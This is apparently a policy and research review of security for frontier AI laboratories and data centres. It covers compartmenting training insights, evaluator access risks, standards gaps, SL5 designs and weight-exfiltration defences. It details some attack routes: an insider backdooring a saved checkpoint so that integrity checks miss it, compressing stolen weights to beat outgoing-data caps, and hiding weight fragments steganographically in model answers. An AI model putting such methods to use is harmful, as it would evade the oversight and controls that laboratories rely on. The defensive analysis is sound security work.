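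ISL3 adds that enforcement. The two teams become compartments with codewords, ALPINE for training and SUMMIT for data, and their members sign separate confidentiality agreements. An ALPINE researcher writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and sends it through a logged channel. Monitoring software raises an alert because ALPINE has never sent anything to SUMMIT before, so a spy who tries to collect material from many compartments leaves a record.

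At ISL4, two people in ALPINE must approve the request. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder with full control of SUMMIT's servers still can't read ALPINE's files. The summary carries a hidden mark that identifies the recipient, and the operating system tracks any document Dr Chen writes that draws on the summary.

At ISL5 she does not know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who may not see the technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary inside their own shielded building, a security officer reviews it, and two people hand it over on a storage device. No network connects the compartments, so an attacker has to attack each one separately.

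These measures protect the recipe well against someone who has broken into Dr Chen's computer, but much less well against a member of ALPINE, who can memorise a short recipe and repeat it years later. RAND accepts that even at ISL5 a recruited insider can reach everything in their own compartment. Hidden marks on documents don't help if the insider retypes the contents. A better countermeasure, also from ISL4, is to plant slightly different versions of a recipe, so that a leaked setting identifies its source. Otherwise the levels work mainly by reducing how many people know the secret, so a recipe that hundreds of engineers need every day will remain hard to protect at any level.

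### What the top two levels would cost a laboratory

ISL1 and ISL2 are close to normal good practice, and ISL3 resembles security at defence contractors. ISL4 and ISL5 would change researchers' personal lives as well as their work.

| | ISL4 | ISL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Staff need approval for international trips, especially to high-risk places | Security officials and senior managers review risky trips and may forbid them |
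| Remote work | Only from a few approved, fixed office locations | None on protected insights |
| Vetting | Staff with top-level access report relationships that could expose them to pressure; a security team monitors their movements, meetings and communications | Access only for people cleared by a single government, with no routine sharing with foreign staff |
| Discussion | Reviewers check papers, blog posts and social media; the most sensitive talks take place in soundproof rooms | No discussion outside approved secure areas, and no membership of two top compartments at once |
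| Daily life | No personal phones in secure areas, searches on leaving, compulsory holidays so that a stand-in may notice misuse | Possibly living on site |

The ban on belonging to two compartments may harm research most, because new ideas in AI often combine work on data, architecture and training. Secure buildings and government clearances also take years to arrange, so RAND advises laboratories that may one day need ISL4 or ISL5 to start planning now.

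Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not estimate how much these rules would slow research, which a laboratory would need to know to decide whether the rules are worthwhile. By a rough calculation, if algorithms keep improving as fast as they did from 2012 to 2023, an insight that halves the computing power needed for a given result gives a laboratory about eight months' lead, provided nobody else finds it. Rules that slowed all of the laboratory's research by a quarter would use up that lead in 32 months. Strict secrecy therefore makes most sense for a few insights that would stay valuable for a long time, or for those that would help someone build a weapon.

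The experts disagreed along similar lines. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security was expensive, but they differed over whether the insights were valuable enough to justify the expense. Views also varied with professional background. Some specialists in conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most experts from the intelligence world considered them essential for defending against states.

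### Why RAND calls the framework conditional

RAND's framework describes what an organisation would probably have to do if it wanted to protect a given insight against a given class of attacker. It does not specify which insights laboratories should protect or which level they should aim for, so a laboratory could reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its insights.

One reason is that the right answer depends on facts about each insight, such as how soon someone else will discover it. The other is that people disagree about whether secrecy is good for the world. A technique that improves medical reasoning should be treated differently from one that makes weapons easier to build, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard the spread of general improvements as a contested policy question. Their caution is sensible, but it leaves the hardest decision to companies, which have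 a commercial reason to keep useful discoveries from competitors whether or not publishing them would be dangerous.

### What outside testers need, and what could go wrong

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside a laboratory that check its models for dangerous abilities, hidden aims or weak safeguards. They need some access to the model, which could help a thief. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, set up a taskforce to map the risks. The taskforce held three online workshops from October to December 2025, and the resulting study draws on 39 experts. It covers only closed models, whose weights are not public, and excludes testing by regulators.

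Google paid for the project. According to RUSI's *Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce*, the members included staff of Google and Google DeepMind as well as people from evaluators such as METR and Irregular. Both groups have an interest in the terms of evaluators' access.

Hurel and colleagues use three levels of access that other researchers had proposed. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the answers, but they can try only a limited number of prompts and may misjudge why the model answered as it did. Grey-box access adds partial information about the model's workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and may allow testers to retrain it on their own examples. White-box access gives testers the weights, the training data and the reasons behind the design.

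The study then sets eight kinds of access against seven security risks and one outcome, "weaponisation", which means using the model to do real-world harm. The resulting Access–Risk Matrix has these ratings for the seven risks:

| Kind of access | Model theft | Rebuilding its abilities | Tampering | Jailbreak | Accidental exposure | Stolen logins | Access that outlasts the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
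| Prompts and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading model internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing model internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
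| Tools and connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

A "high" rating means the access is a main route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means it helps, and "low" means it contributes little or only indirectly. The ratings don't measure how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. Permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access overall, since a dishonest tester could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. But prompt access alone can support distillation, so Hurel and colleagues want security controls for every kind of access.

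The matrix is more useful as a checklist than as a measurement. The team calls its ratings indicative and expects to revise them, and some look inconsistent. For example, the matrix has no rating for the risk of stolen logins from access to tools and connections, even though that access includes the credentials software uses to log in and an earlier table in the same study links the two.

Most of the real cases in the study also do not involve evaluators. The closest is Meta's release of LLaMA to approved outside researchers in February 2023, after which the full weights appeared on a public file-sharing network. The leak shows that a laboratory can lose control of weights once it hands out copies, but it is weak evidence about testers who work on the laboratory's own systems. Testers can cause other kinds of accidents. In July 2026, for example, Irregular told OpenAI that a misconfigured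 test had let models reach the public internet.

### Gaps and recommendations

Hurel and colleagues found no international standard for giving testers access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, and some companies allow almost no outside access to their unreleased models. There is no comprehensive public system for reporting misuse of models, so the team had little evidence about which of the risks it described had occurred.

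It recommends that developers, testers and governments adopt the same terms for levels of access and agree on which tests need which level. Testers should ask only for what a test requires, and developers should build test environments that make it technically difficult to take more. The proposed controls include logins that expire automatically, protected hardware for work on weights, a security check of the tester before the test, and a deadline for telling the developer about dangerous abilities. Companies should share information about incidents and use it to correct the matrix.

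*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) had already called for parts of this programme: common guidelines, international technical standards and national bodies to accredit evaluators. The hard part is deciding how much access is enough. Hurel and colleagues ask the field to define "adequate access" but do not try to define it themselves.

### Secrecy against outside testing

White-box access gives testers a laboratory's training methods and design reasoning, which RAND's insight levels would confine to a few employees. RAND's argument about size also applies here, because a tester who examines weights in a room controlled by the laboratory cannot memorize a terabyte of data but can remember a training trick. For supervised visits, the loss of insights may therefore be a greater danger than the theft of the model, although the matrix rates reading a model's internals as high for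 theft and only medium for rebuilding its abilities.

Restricting evaluators' access also creates risks. Apollo Research (2026), an evaluator that specialises in models that deceive their developers, warns that without deeper access, governments and outside testers may soon struggle to verify rigorous claims about loss of control. Apollo would benefit from deeper access, but its technical point is sound because a model may behave well in every test conversation and still have a backdoor that none of them triggers.

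The summary that Dr Chen received suggests a partial solution. Many tests require a version of the model without safeguards, or a view of its internal activity, but not the recipe used to train it. A laboratory could give evaluators that access on its own machines and keep the recipe in its compartment. This would not work for every test, because checking for poisoned training data requires seeing the data.

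Companies can grant evaluators deep access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write before answering. METR stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions. This reasoning helps testers look for hidden aims, but a competitor could also use it for distillation, so the terms for storing and deleting it matter.

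Governments can override such agreements. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that on 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic responded by cutting off every customer. ISL5 would similarly restrict access to a laboratory's most sensitive insights by nationality, which would exclude a foreign evaluator however good its security was.

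## Reviews of data-centre security and existing standards

Data-centre builders and operators are responsible for much of what RAND recommends for protecting model weights. They usually choose their defences by following published security standards. Between September 2025 and August 2026, five American policy organisations examined whether those standards and related laws suit AI data centres. All five found serious gaps, but they disagreed about which were most urgent and what the government should do.

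### Standards written for other buildings

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used standards with one specific case: a data centre that has a single owner, serves a single customer, and trains frontier models. Shared data centres, and those that run finished models, raise further problems that the think tank left for later work. Its survey included these standards:

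| Standard | Purpose | Limit when the target is an AI training run |
|---|---|---|
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | Lists security outcomes that any organisation should aim for | Does not specify technical measures |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Catalogue of security measures for US federal systems | Often leaves the organisation to decide which of its data a measure applies to |
| NIST SP 800-171 | Protects sensitive but unclassified government information held by contractors | Does not cover a laboratory's own weights unless they count as such information |
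| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary method for managing the risks of AI | Says little about chips and networks |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Certifies that an organisation manages information security systematically | The organisation chooses its measures from its own assessment of risk |
| SOC 2 | Auditor's report on a service provider's security | The auditor checks measures that the provider itself designed |
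| Cloud Security Alliance control matrices | Security measures for cloud services and AI | Need extending to cover AI hardware and the attackers it attracts |

The Foundation for American Innovation does not consider these standards bad. They work in the settings their authors had in mind, and many of their measures still apply to AI. It found six areas in which their assumptions fail:

- Ordinary security equipment inspects data entering or leaving a building. In a training cluster, enormous volumes of data move between chips inside the building, and the networks that connect the chips have no points at which to inspect it.
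- Administrators control servers through a separate management network. Each server has a small extra computer, the baseboard management controller, that can restart or reprogram it. An intruder who gets into this network may be able to take over the whole cluster.
- Only a few companies make the chips, network cards and firmware (the software built into hardware), so buyers have little power to demand better security.
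- The standards do not adequately cover checkpoints, the copies of a model that training software saves along the way.
- Monitoring tools may be unable to keep up with the data, and stopping a run to investigate an alarm wastes expensive computing time.
- Outside classified facilities, the standards rarely call for enough shielding against the signals that hardware leaks.

### How an altered checkpoint could pass inspection

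One gap concerns checkpoints, which training software saves so that it can resume after a breakdown. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) write in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft publication for NIST, that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, so an attacker who copies one has stolen the weights as they stood when it was saved.

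One measure in SP 800-53, called SI-7, requires an organisation to use tools that detect unauthorised changes to software, firmware and information. The text has a blank in which the organisation writes what the tools must check. Suppose a laboratory writes in its operating systems, its firmware and its security settings, which would be a sensible list for an office network. An attack could then go as follows:

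1. The attacker steals the login of an engineer who has permission to write to the checkpoint storage, or bribes the engineer.
2. The attacker copies the latest checkpoint, trains the copy briefly to add a backdoor, and saves the altered file under the original name.
3. A chip fails. The training software loads the altered file and carries on.
4. The integrity tools raise no alarm, because nothing on the laboratory's list has changed.

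An auditor could truthfully report that the laboratory complies with SI-7. Other parts of SP 800-53 require logs and limit who can open files, but this engineer's account is allowed to write there. The attack could still fail, because a newer checkpoint may replace the altered one before anything breaks down, or further training may weaken the backdoor. A thief who only wants the weights has an easier job, since copying the file is enough.

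The laboratory could close much of this gap by adding checkpoints to its list. Its software would digitally sign each checkpoint when saving it and refuse to load any without a valid signature, though an attacker who controlled the training software could still sign an altered file. Since the existing standard already allows this, the Foundation for American Innovation recommends an "overlay", an official supplement that specifies such details for one kind of system. It would start from the SP 800-53 measures for high-impact systems and state where chip networks and management networks need something different. The think tank also wants operators to give the management network the strictest protection and to prepare response plans for weight theft, checkpoint poisoning and sabotage of training data.

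Comparing documents with possible attacks can't show how well any given site is defended. A laboratory may have signed its checkpoints for years without any standard requiring it, or may comply with a standard only on paper. The five organisations relied on documents and expert opinion, so their findings concern what operators are required or advised to do. Finding out what operators actually do requires inspections, such as Gladstone AI's site visits, or authorised attacks.

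### Theft, sabotage or a power cut

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* concentrates on the theft of models and on sabotage by foreign states. Its co-authors, Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich, drew on interviews with and input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. They gave priority to weaknesses that are unique to AI hardware, that only an advanced state could exploit, and for which several suppliers share responsibility, so that each can leave the problem to the others. This led them to three neglected kinds of attack:

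- AI chips are probably poorly defended against side-channel attacks. Manufacturers keep their designs private, so independent researchers can hardly test them.
- Supply-chain attackers could tamper with cables, cooling and power equipment as well as chips.
- Intruders could copy the weights out through the main network, the management network or a hidden channel.

IAPS considers these three attacks the most neglected, but they are not necessarily the most likely. RAND's experts thought that even the strongest attackers were more likely to succeed with bribery than with side channels, so an operator that dealt only with these three would still be exposed to easier attacks. IAPS's choice partly reflects the scope of its study, which is limited to decisions about planning, building and operating data centres.

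*Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025), a study for the think tank New America, is broader in scope but draws on fewer interviews: five, along with more than 100 published sources. Lee divides a data centre's security into six layers: hardware and computing, network and storage, model and data, software, physical access, and geopolitics. Each, in Lee's view, needs technical measures, company policies and government action. At the software layer, for instance, engineers would test programs by attacking them, the company would allow only tested programs into its data centres, and the government would give contracts only to operators that met its rules for secure software.

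The framework helps identify missing responsibilities, but it does not rank the 18 combinations of layer and approach. One of the weaknesses Lee describes as specific to AI hardware is that chips can fail to separate one job's memory from the next, which could expose weights or training data to a later user. Guo and Tomlinson warn of the same problem in data centres that several customers share. The Foundation for American Innovation considers the case of a single customer, which leaves out most of this danger.

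Lee considers the technical needs "generally well known", because RAND has listed measures for each security level and the Institute for Progress, another think tank, has described what SL4 requires of a data centre. On this view, the main problem is a lack of incentives. IAPS, however, argues that defences against advanced states still need research. Both views can be right for different security levels. An operator can already buy most of what SL2 requires, but some of the equipment for SL5 did not exist when RAND proposed it.

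The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) is about keeping data centres running. The think tank worked with graduate researchers at Columbia University from February to June 2026, using published sources and some interviews. It judged power disruptions, armed attacks and cyberattacks to be the most acute threats. On 1 March, Iranian drones struck three Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, in what the think tank calls the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI.

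Attackers can also target the utilities a data centre relies on. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, spent ten months inside a small Massachusetts utility that supplies electricity and treats drinking water. Conversely, hackers who controlled the scheduling of a data centre's work could make its power demand jump or fall by more than 100 megawatts, which might set off failures across the local grid. The American Security Project found that no federal agency is responsible for the links between water systems and data centres. No federal rule requires background checks for people with access to AI data centres, although RAND's security levels include screening from SL3 upwards.

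This evidence weakens the argument in IAPS's *AI Integrity* that market forces take care of availability. A company has good commercial reasons to buy backup generators, but it can't shoot down drones or secure a town's water supply. However, none of these incidents involved the theft or alteration of a model. The American Security Project also treats a shortage of computing capacity as a security problem, since spare data centres can take over when others fail. It calls for at least $500 billion of extra investment in computing by 2030 and $2 billion in cyber and physical defences, a plan that would do much more to keep services running than to protect secrets.

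In *The Invisible Backbone* (August 2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation looks beyond data centres and uses published sources to assess AI as a whole against the US government's test for critical infrastructure. The group is mainly worried about attacks that exploit how AI works, such as data poisoning and distillation, and about the small number of companies that build the underlying models. A flaw in one model could spread to everything built on it. The group also points out that large power transformers can take months or years to replace, and that most AI data centres have only short-term backup power.

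### What they want governments to do

IAPS makes four recommendations to Western governments, with an American version of each:

- Develop a security standard for AI data centres, beginning with current best practice and later adding levels that would stop advanced states. NIST would write it with the defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies.
- Pay for research on chips that resist side-channel attacks, on supply chains, and on preventing the theft of weights. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would appoint two programme managers for hardware and supply-chain security.
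- Share information about incidents and near misses between AI companies and governments. OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023, because it judged that the attacker was acting alone.
- Identify the important components that now come from China and move their production to more trusted places.

IAPS wants governments to act early because security is cheaper to design into a building than to add later, and because companies do not bear all the harm a breach causes to society. It admits that foreign states also frequently break into high-security government systems, so a government standard would not guarantee protection.

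All five organisations want some official baseline, but they propose different ways of achieving it. Lee would fine operators for weak security and reward strong security with measures such as tax breaks or access to federal land. In comments to the government, the Institute for Progress (IFP, 2025) suggested making federal help for the most advanced AI data centres conditional on existing standards, including the top level of the Pentagon's certification for contractors and the strictest level of FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use. This would raise the minimum sooner than a new standard could. But FedRAMP relies on SP 800-53, so an operator could meet this condition and still have the checkpoint problem.

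### The dispute over critical infrastructure

In the United States, "critical infrastructure" means systems so vital that their loss would debilitate security, the economy, or public health or safety. NSM-22, a presidential memorandum of April 2024, lists 16 critical infrastructure sectors, which do not include AI, and gives each a lead federal agency.

Both the American Security Project and Americans for Responsible Innovation want the president to add a seventeenth critical infrastructure sector, but they would define it differently. The American Security Project would limit it to the largest and most strategic AI data centres. Americans for Responsible Innovation would include model developers, chip design and manufacturing, and the services that deliver AI to customers.

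According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, designation should have several effects:

- One agency would coordinate the government's work with the industry and develop security standards for it.
- The government would identify the most important companies and give them priority for help.
- Intelligence agencies would assess threats to AI and share what they legally could with companies.
- Companies would have to report serious incidents under a 2022 law known as CIRCIA.
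- The lead agency could coordinate emergency production powers, financing and faster permits.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has proposed four conditions for a new critical infrastructure sector. Its members must perform common functions, its disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must fail to manage its risks, and it must benefit from coordination. The condition about existing rules is the hardest for AI to meet. When the White House renewed the list of sectors in 2024, it did not add two other candidates, space systems and the bioeconomy. Officials said that space was already part of many sectors and that the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough.

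Both reasons could count against AI. Data centres already fall under several existing sectors, and Lee says NSM-22 designated them a critical part of US infrastructure. The American Security Project answers that this leaves them under several agencies, with no single agency in charge. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that no authority manages AI's risks as a whole, and that weight theft, distillation and the poisoning of training data have no parallel elsewhere. That reply is convincing for attacks on models, but weaker for the threats the American Security Project puts first, because drones, blackouts and water failures also endanger many other kinds of building.

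Another objection is that overly strict security requirements could limit innovation, keep out small firms and harm American competitiveness. RAND warns of this in a study of how government could promote stronger security at AI companies.

Designation might also achieve less than its supporters hope. Both organisations recommend minimum security standards separately, so a new sector would not by itself make any site safer. Incident reporting may not require a new sector either, since IAPS proposes that the Department of Homeland Security include relevant AI data centres when it writes the detailed rule under CIRCIA. The strongest reason for designation is therefore that it would assign a lead agency, because nobody in government is currently responsible for responding when an attack on an AI data centre also involves its power, water and foreign suppliers.

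### What had become official by late 2026

| Proposal | Official progress |
|---|---|
| A security standard for AI data centres | NIST published a voluntary draft analysis in July 2026; the European standards body ETSI published a specification in May 2026 |
| Designation as critical infrastructure | Not adopted when Americans for Responsible Innovation made its case in August 2026 |
| Compulsory incident reporting | The detailed CIRCIA rule was still to come in June 2026 |
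| Security conditions for building on federal land | President Biden imposed one in January 2025; President Trump revoked the order that July |
| RAND's security levels | Widely used by researchers, but not a legal requirement |

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. A year later, Guo and Tomlinson confirmed in their draft for NIST that established standards, guidelines and best practices for these data centres were lacking. They compared AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has an SP 800-53 overlay, and plan to use that overlay in writing the new guidelines. The Foundation for American Innovation recommended a similar approach in February. Its recommendation may not be independent support, because the American Security Project names Bennett Tomlinson as the author of the foundation's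 analysis, and one of the draft's two authors has the same name.

The draft covers management controllers, firmware and chip memory in detail. It also suggests limiting the rate at which data enters and leaves some high-security sites, as RAND had proposed, but it gives no figure and does not use RAND's levels. Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel to a separate initiative. These areas include most of the American Security Project's concerns and one of the three attacks that IAPS considers neglected.

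Voluntary NIST documents can become binding through contracts. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that federal contractors already have to follow SP 800-53, and says the finished AI guidance may enter procurement rules the same way. Public comment on the draft guidance closed on 25 September 2026.

European standards bodies have made more progress on general requirements. ETSI (2026) describes its specification, TS 104 033, as a systematic security baseline for the computing platforms that train and run models. It applies to data centres and to smaller computers near users, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. A broader European standard, EN 304 223, sets minimum measures against dangers such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. Wired-Gov reports that Britain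 will update its code of practice on AI security to match. The British government has also asked for outside advice on secure AI infrastructure. In reply, the Confidential Computing Consortium's *Response to Call for Information* (2026) warns against relying on perimeter defences.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the official text closest to RAND's approach. Under the code, developers should state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. These roughly match RAND's OC3, but the code does not require a numbered security level. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that follows it therefore has a reason to plan for criminals and dishonest employees, but no explicit duty to reach SL4 or SL5.

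## Designs meant to keep out state attackers

RAND judged in 2024 that no organisation could yet reach SL5, the level meant to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. By August 2026 two groups had published designs for it, though neither design had been built. The SL5 Task Force drafted a standard for a laboratory that develops models privately, and RAND designed a data centre that runs finished ones. Researchers have also used small open models to test how well one of the main defences, limiting how much data can leave, would work.

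### A closed network for developing models

The SL5 Task Force is a nonprofit that began work in March 2025 and has close ties to the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* promises a draft standard, a roadmap and working prototypes. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has six authors, including Lisa Thiergart, the task force's senior director, and Philip Reiner, who runs IST. About 100 engineers and security specialists, some from frontier laboratories, contributed to the technical work. The acknowledgements name OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, but being named does not imply endorsement.

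The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1, dated March 2026, therefore covers only what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

The draft is an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53, the kind of supplement that the Foundation for American Innovation recommended for data centres. The task force reprints each NIST measure verbatim, fills in some of its blanks and adds guidance. SC-7(10) requires organisations to prevent exfiltration but does not specify how, so the task force adds that hardware must cap the flow of data away from the weights. SI-7(15) leaves blank which software's digital signatures an organisation must check, and the task force fills in all code that runs on AI chips with access to protected weights. It does not list checkpoints, so a laboratory that followed only this draft could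 still load an altered checkpoint. Later versions will build on the Pentagon's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret data.

The laboratory's development network has no connection to any outside network. It contains smaller zones called Weight Enclaves, each in a single building. These hold the protected models and every system that needs direct access to the weights, for instance to train a model, run it or study its internal workings. Only tested and signed code runs in an enclave, and nobody can write and run code there interactively. Experiments that a model designs as part of automated research run on confined computers elsewhere in the network.

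The other requirements come with open questions that the task force itself lists:

| Area | Main requirements | Still unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Shielded zones modelled on US rooms for intelligence secrets, with double-door entry traps and no wireless devices | Whether a laboratory's own security chief can credibly certify them |
| Chips | Memory that the host computer cannot read, encrypted links between chips, resistance to tampering | Whether suitable chips will arrive in time |
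| Staff | Five levels of vetting, and two authorised people present in protected zones at all times | Whether private background checks are enough without government help |
| Links between sites | Two encryption devices in series, from different makers | Whether long-distance links can withstand a state at all |
| Incoming data | Quarantine and screening for poisoned or manipulative content | Whether anyone can detect such content reliably |

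The last question, about data poisoning, is the most serious. The task force requires laboratories to screen incoming data but says the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. A laboratory could therefore follow the draft exactly and still train on data that a foreign state had poisoned.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the main processor for part of their memory protection, and commercial chip makers still do not claim that their chips resist physical attacks. An attacker might also combine individually harmless and approved operations into a sequence that leaks data. To prevent this, the task force suggests having the chip's firmware enforce an approved order, or allowing only large pre-checked blocks of operations. Chip makers have to build in such features before they finalise a design, so laboratories would need to negotiate for them years ahead.

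The draft's network has no public-facing systems, so it also avoids the hardest commercial problem, which is protecting a model while selling access to it. The task force argues that a laboratory close to automating its own research would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access. A laboratory that did sell access would need to keep copies of the model outside this network, and the draft has no design for protecting them.

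### RAND's data centre for finished models

*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, which RAND published in August 2026, covers inference, the running of a model after training. The design has three main elements:

- **Partitions.** Operators divide the system into separate realms, so that a break-in to one does not open the others.
- **One-way links.** Data passes between realms through data diodes, devices that physically carry signals in only one direction. An intruder who gets malicious code in through an incoming link cannot use the same link to send anything back.
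- **Formal verification.** Engineers prove mathematically that the protocols for exchanges between realms behave as specified. Testing can only try a sample of cases, whereas a proof covers every case within its assumptions.

RAND applies this approach from the overall concept down to the circuits. It keeps features to a minimum because each extra one gives attackers another target and gives engineers more to prove.

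The design has limited connectivity and fixed software, so it is unsuitable for a public chatbot and cannot support agents that browse the web or research that involves changing the model. RAND recommends the data centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

RAND thinks operators can build these centres now with proven technology, while the task force doubts that suitable chips will be ready. They may disagree because their aims differ, since a facility that runs one finished model with unchanging software needs far less flexibility than a laboratory that trains new ones. But RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping, so its claim applies to the components, not a finished building.

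A diode controls which way data flows, but even a perfect one on the outgoing side has to let the model's answers through. An intruder who controls the model's server could hide pieces of the weights in those answers.

### Why the size of the weights matters

Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes, and hardware limits the outgoing channel to one megabyte a second. Copying the weights would take about 23 days if the thief used the whole channel and customers got nothing. A thief who used only a tenth of it to avoid attention would need about 231 days. The channel could still carry roughly 150,000 words of text a second, enough to serve many customers.

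Hardware should enforce the limit on outgoing data, because an intruder who has taken over the servers can change any setting in their software. A hardware limit holds even if nobody notices the break-in. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* gives no figure for the limit and tells laboratories to base it on the size of their models. According to the inference-verification study discussed below, Anthropic already limits outgoing data.

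A thief's best way around these defenses is to compress the model's weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) noted in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that companies need their compressed models to run quickly, but a thief does not. Their method sorts the weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest match from a short codebook. After the theft, the thief retrains the model to repair the damage from compression.

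They tried this on Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, and report 16-fold compression with a 1.6 percent loss in accuracy on a broad test of knowledge. Repairing the model took retraining on one billion tokens of text, about 0.01 percent of what its makers had used. The same retraining applied to random numbers produced a model that did no better than guessing, so the knowledge came from the compressed weights. The team suggests that 160-fold compression may be possible for a model with 70 billion weights. They based that figure on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals and did not show that the restored model worked.

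The next table applies these ratios to the two-terabyte model. The last column uses the monthly limit that RAND proposed in 2024 for isolated networks at SL5.

| Compression | Size of the copy | Time at 1 megabyte a second | Time at 50 gigabytes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 terabytes | 23 days | 40 months |
| 10-fold (RAND's minimum planning assumption) | 200 gigabytes | 2.3 days | 4 months |
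| 16-fold (tested on a small model) | 125 gigabytes | 35 hours | 2.5 months |
| 160-fold (suggested for a larger model) | 12.5 gigabytes | 3.5 hours | About a week |

A faster theft is also less likely to be caught. Brown and colleagues assume that defenders have the same chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, so a thief who needs *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 1 percent, a 23-day theft succeeds about 79 percent of the time, and compressing the weights 16-fold raises that to almost 99 percent. The team also tested ways to make weights harder to compress or find, but preferred a hidden watermark, which takes few resources. A watermark helps an owner prove where a stolen model came from but does not prevent the theft.

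Defenders can use compression as well, since shorter answers allow a tighter cap on the data leaving a server. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, asked a model to rewrite its answers briefly and then encoded the result, which shrank the answers to about 3 percent of their original size. In a more extreme version, a small model drafts an answer and asks a large one ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits have to leave the protected server. Depending on the test, this fixed 7 to 72 percent of the problems that the small model had got wrong and a larger one had solved.

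Much of that gain came from having the small model review its own work. On one set of school mathematics problems, it fixed 23 percent with the large model's help and 19 percent when it answered its own questions. On harder competition problems, it did slightly better alone. Customers who got ten bits would therefore be using something much closer to the small model than to the large model they were paying for.

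### Checking answers for hidden copies

A cap on outgoing data applies equally to all of it. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to stop most of the permitted traffic from carrying stolen data. They assume an attacker fully controls the server that runs the model and has an accomplice who poses as a customer. The server could hide stolen data in normal-looking answers, a technique called steganography. For example, it could write "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1.

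The defence relies on the way models choose their words. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one with a pseudorandom number generated from a starting value, the seed. The same model with the same prompt and seed should nearly always produce the same token. The check has three steps:

1. A logging system that the attacker cannot alter records each prompt, answer and seed.
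2. A separate, trusted server picks some of these records at random. It feeds the prompt and answer through its own copy of the model and works out which token should have appeared at each position.
3. It flags tokens that an honest server would have been very unlikely to choose with that seed.

The trusted server can check a whole answer in one pass, which takes much less computation than writing the answer token by token. It needs to check only a random sample of answers. If 1 percent of answers contained stolen data, 460 checks would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one.

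However, uncompromised servers can produce different tokens from the same input, because computers round numbers as they add them and the order of the additions varies with how busy the system is. In the team's experiments, this left about 2 percent of tokens undetermined, and a thief can hide data in those. If the checker would accept either of two tokens, the thief can send one bit by choosing between them, and a choice among *k* acceptable tokens can carry log₂ *k* bits. Without any check, the thief could choose any token in the model's vocabulary and send about 16 bits with each one.

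Rinberg and colleagues measured this leftover capacity on four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights. They took 500 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations and generated up to 500 tokens for each. Their scoring method wrongly gave about 0.1 percent of honest tokens the worst possible score, so they added a second test of whether the token was among the model's most likely candidates. If the cut-off is the top eight candidates, a token that fails the first test but passes the second can carry at most three bits.

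For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check left a thief with less than 0.5 percent of the original capacity, which makes the theft at least 200 times slower. In the two-terabyte example, a 200-fold slowdown would extend the theft from 23 days to almost 13 years. The 16-fold compression that Brown and colleagues demonstrated would cut that to about 290 days, and the 160-fold compression they think possible would cut it to 29 days, only slightly longer than the original 23.

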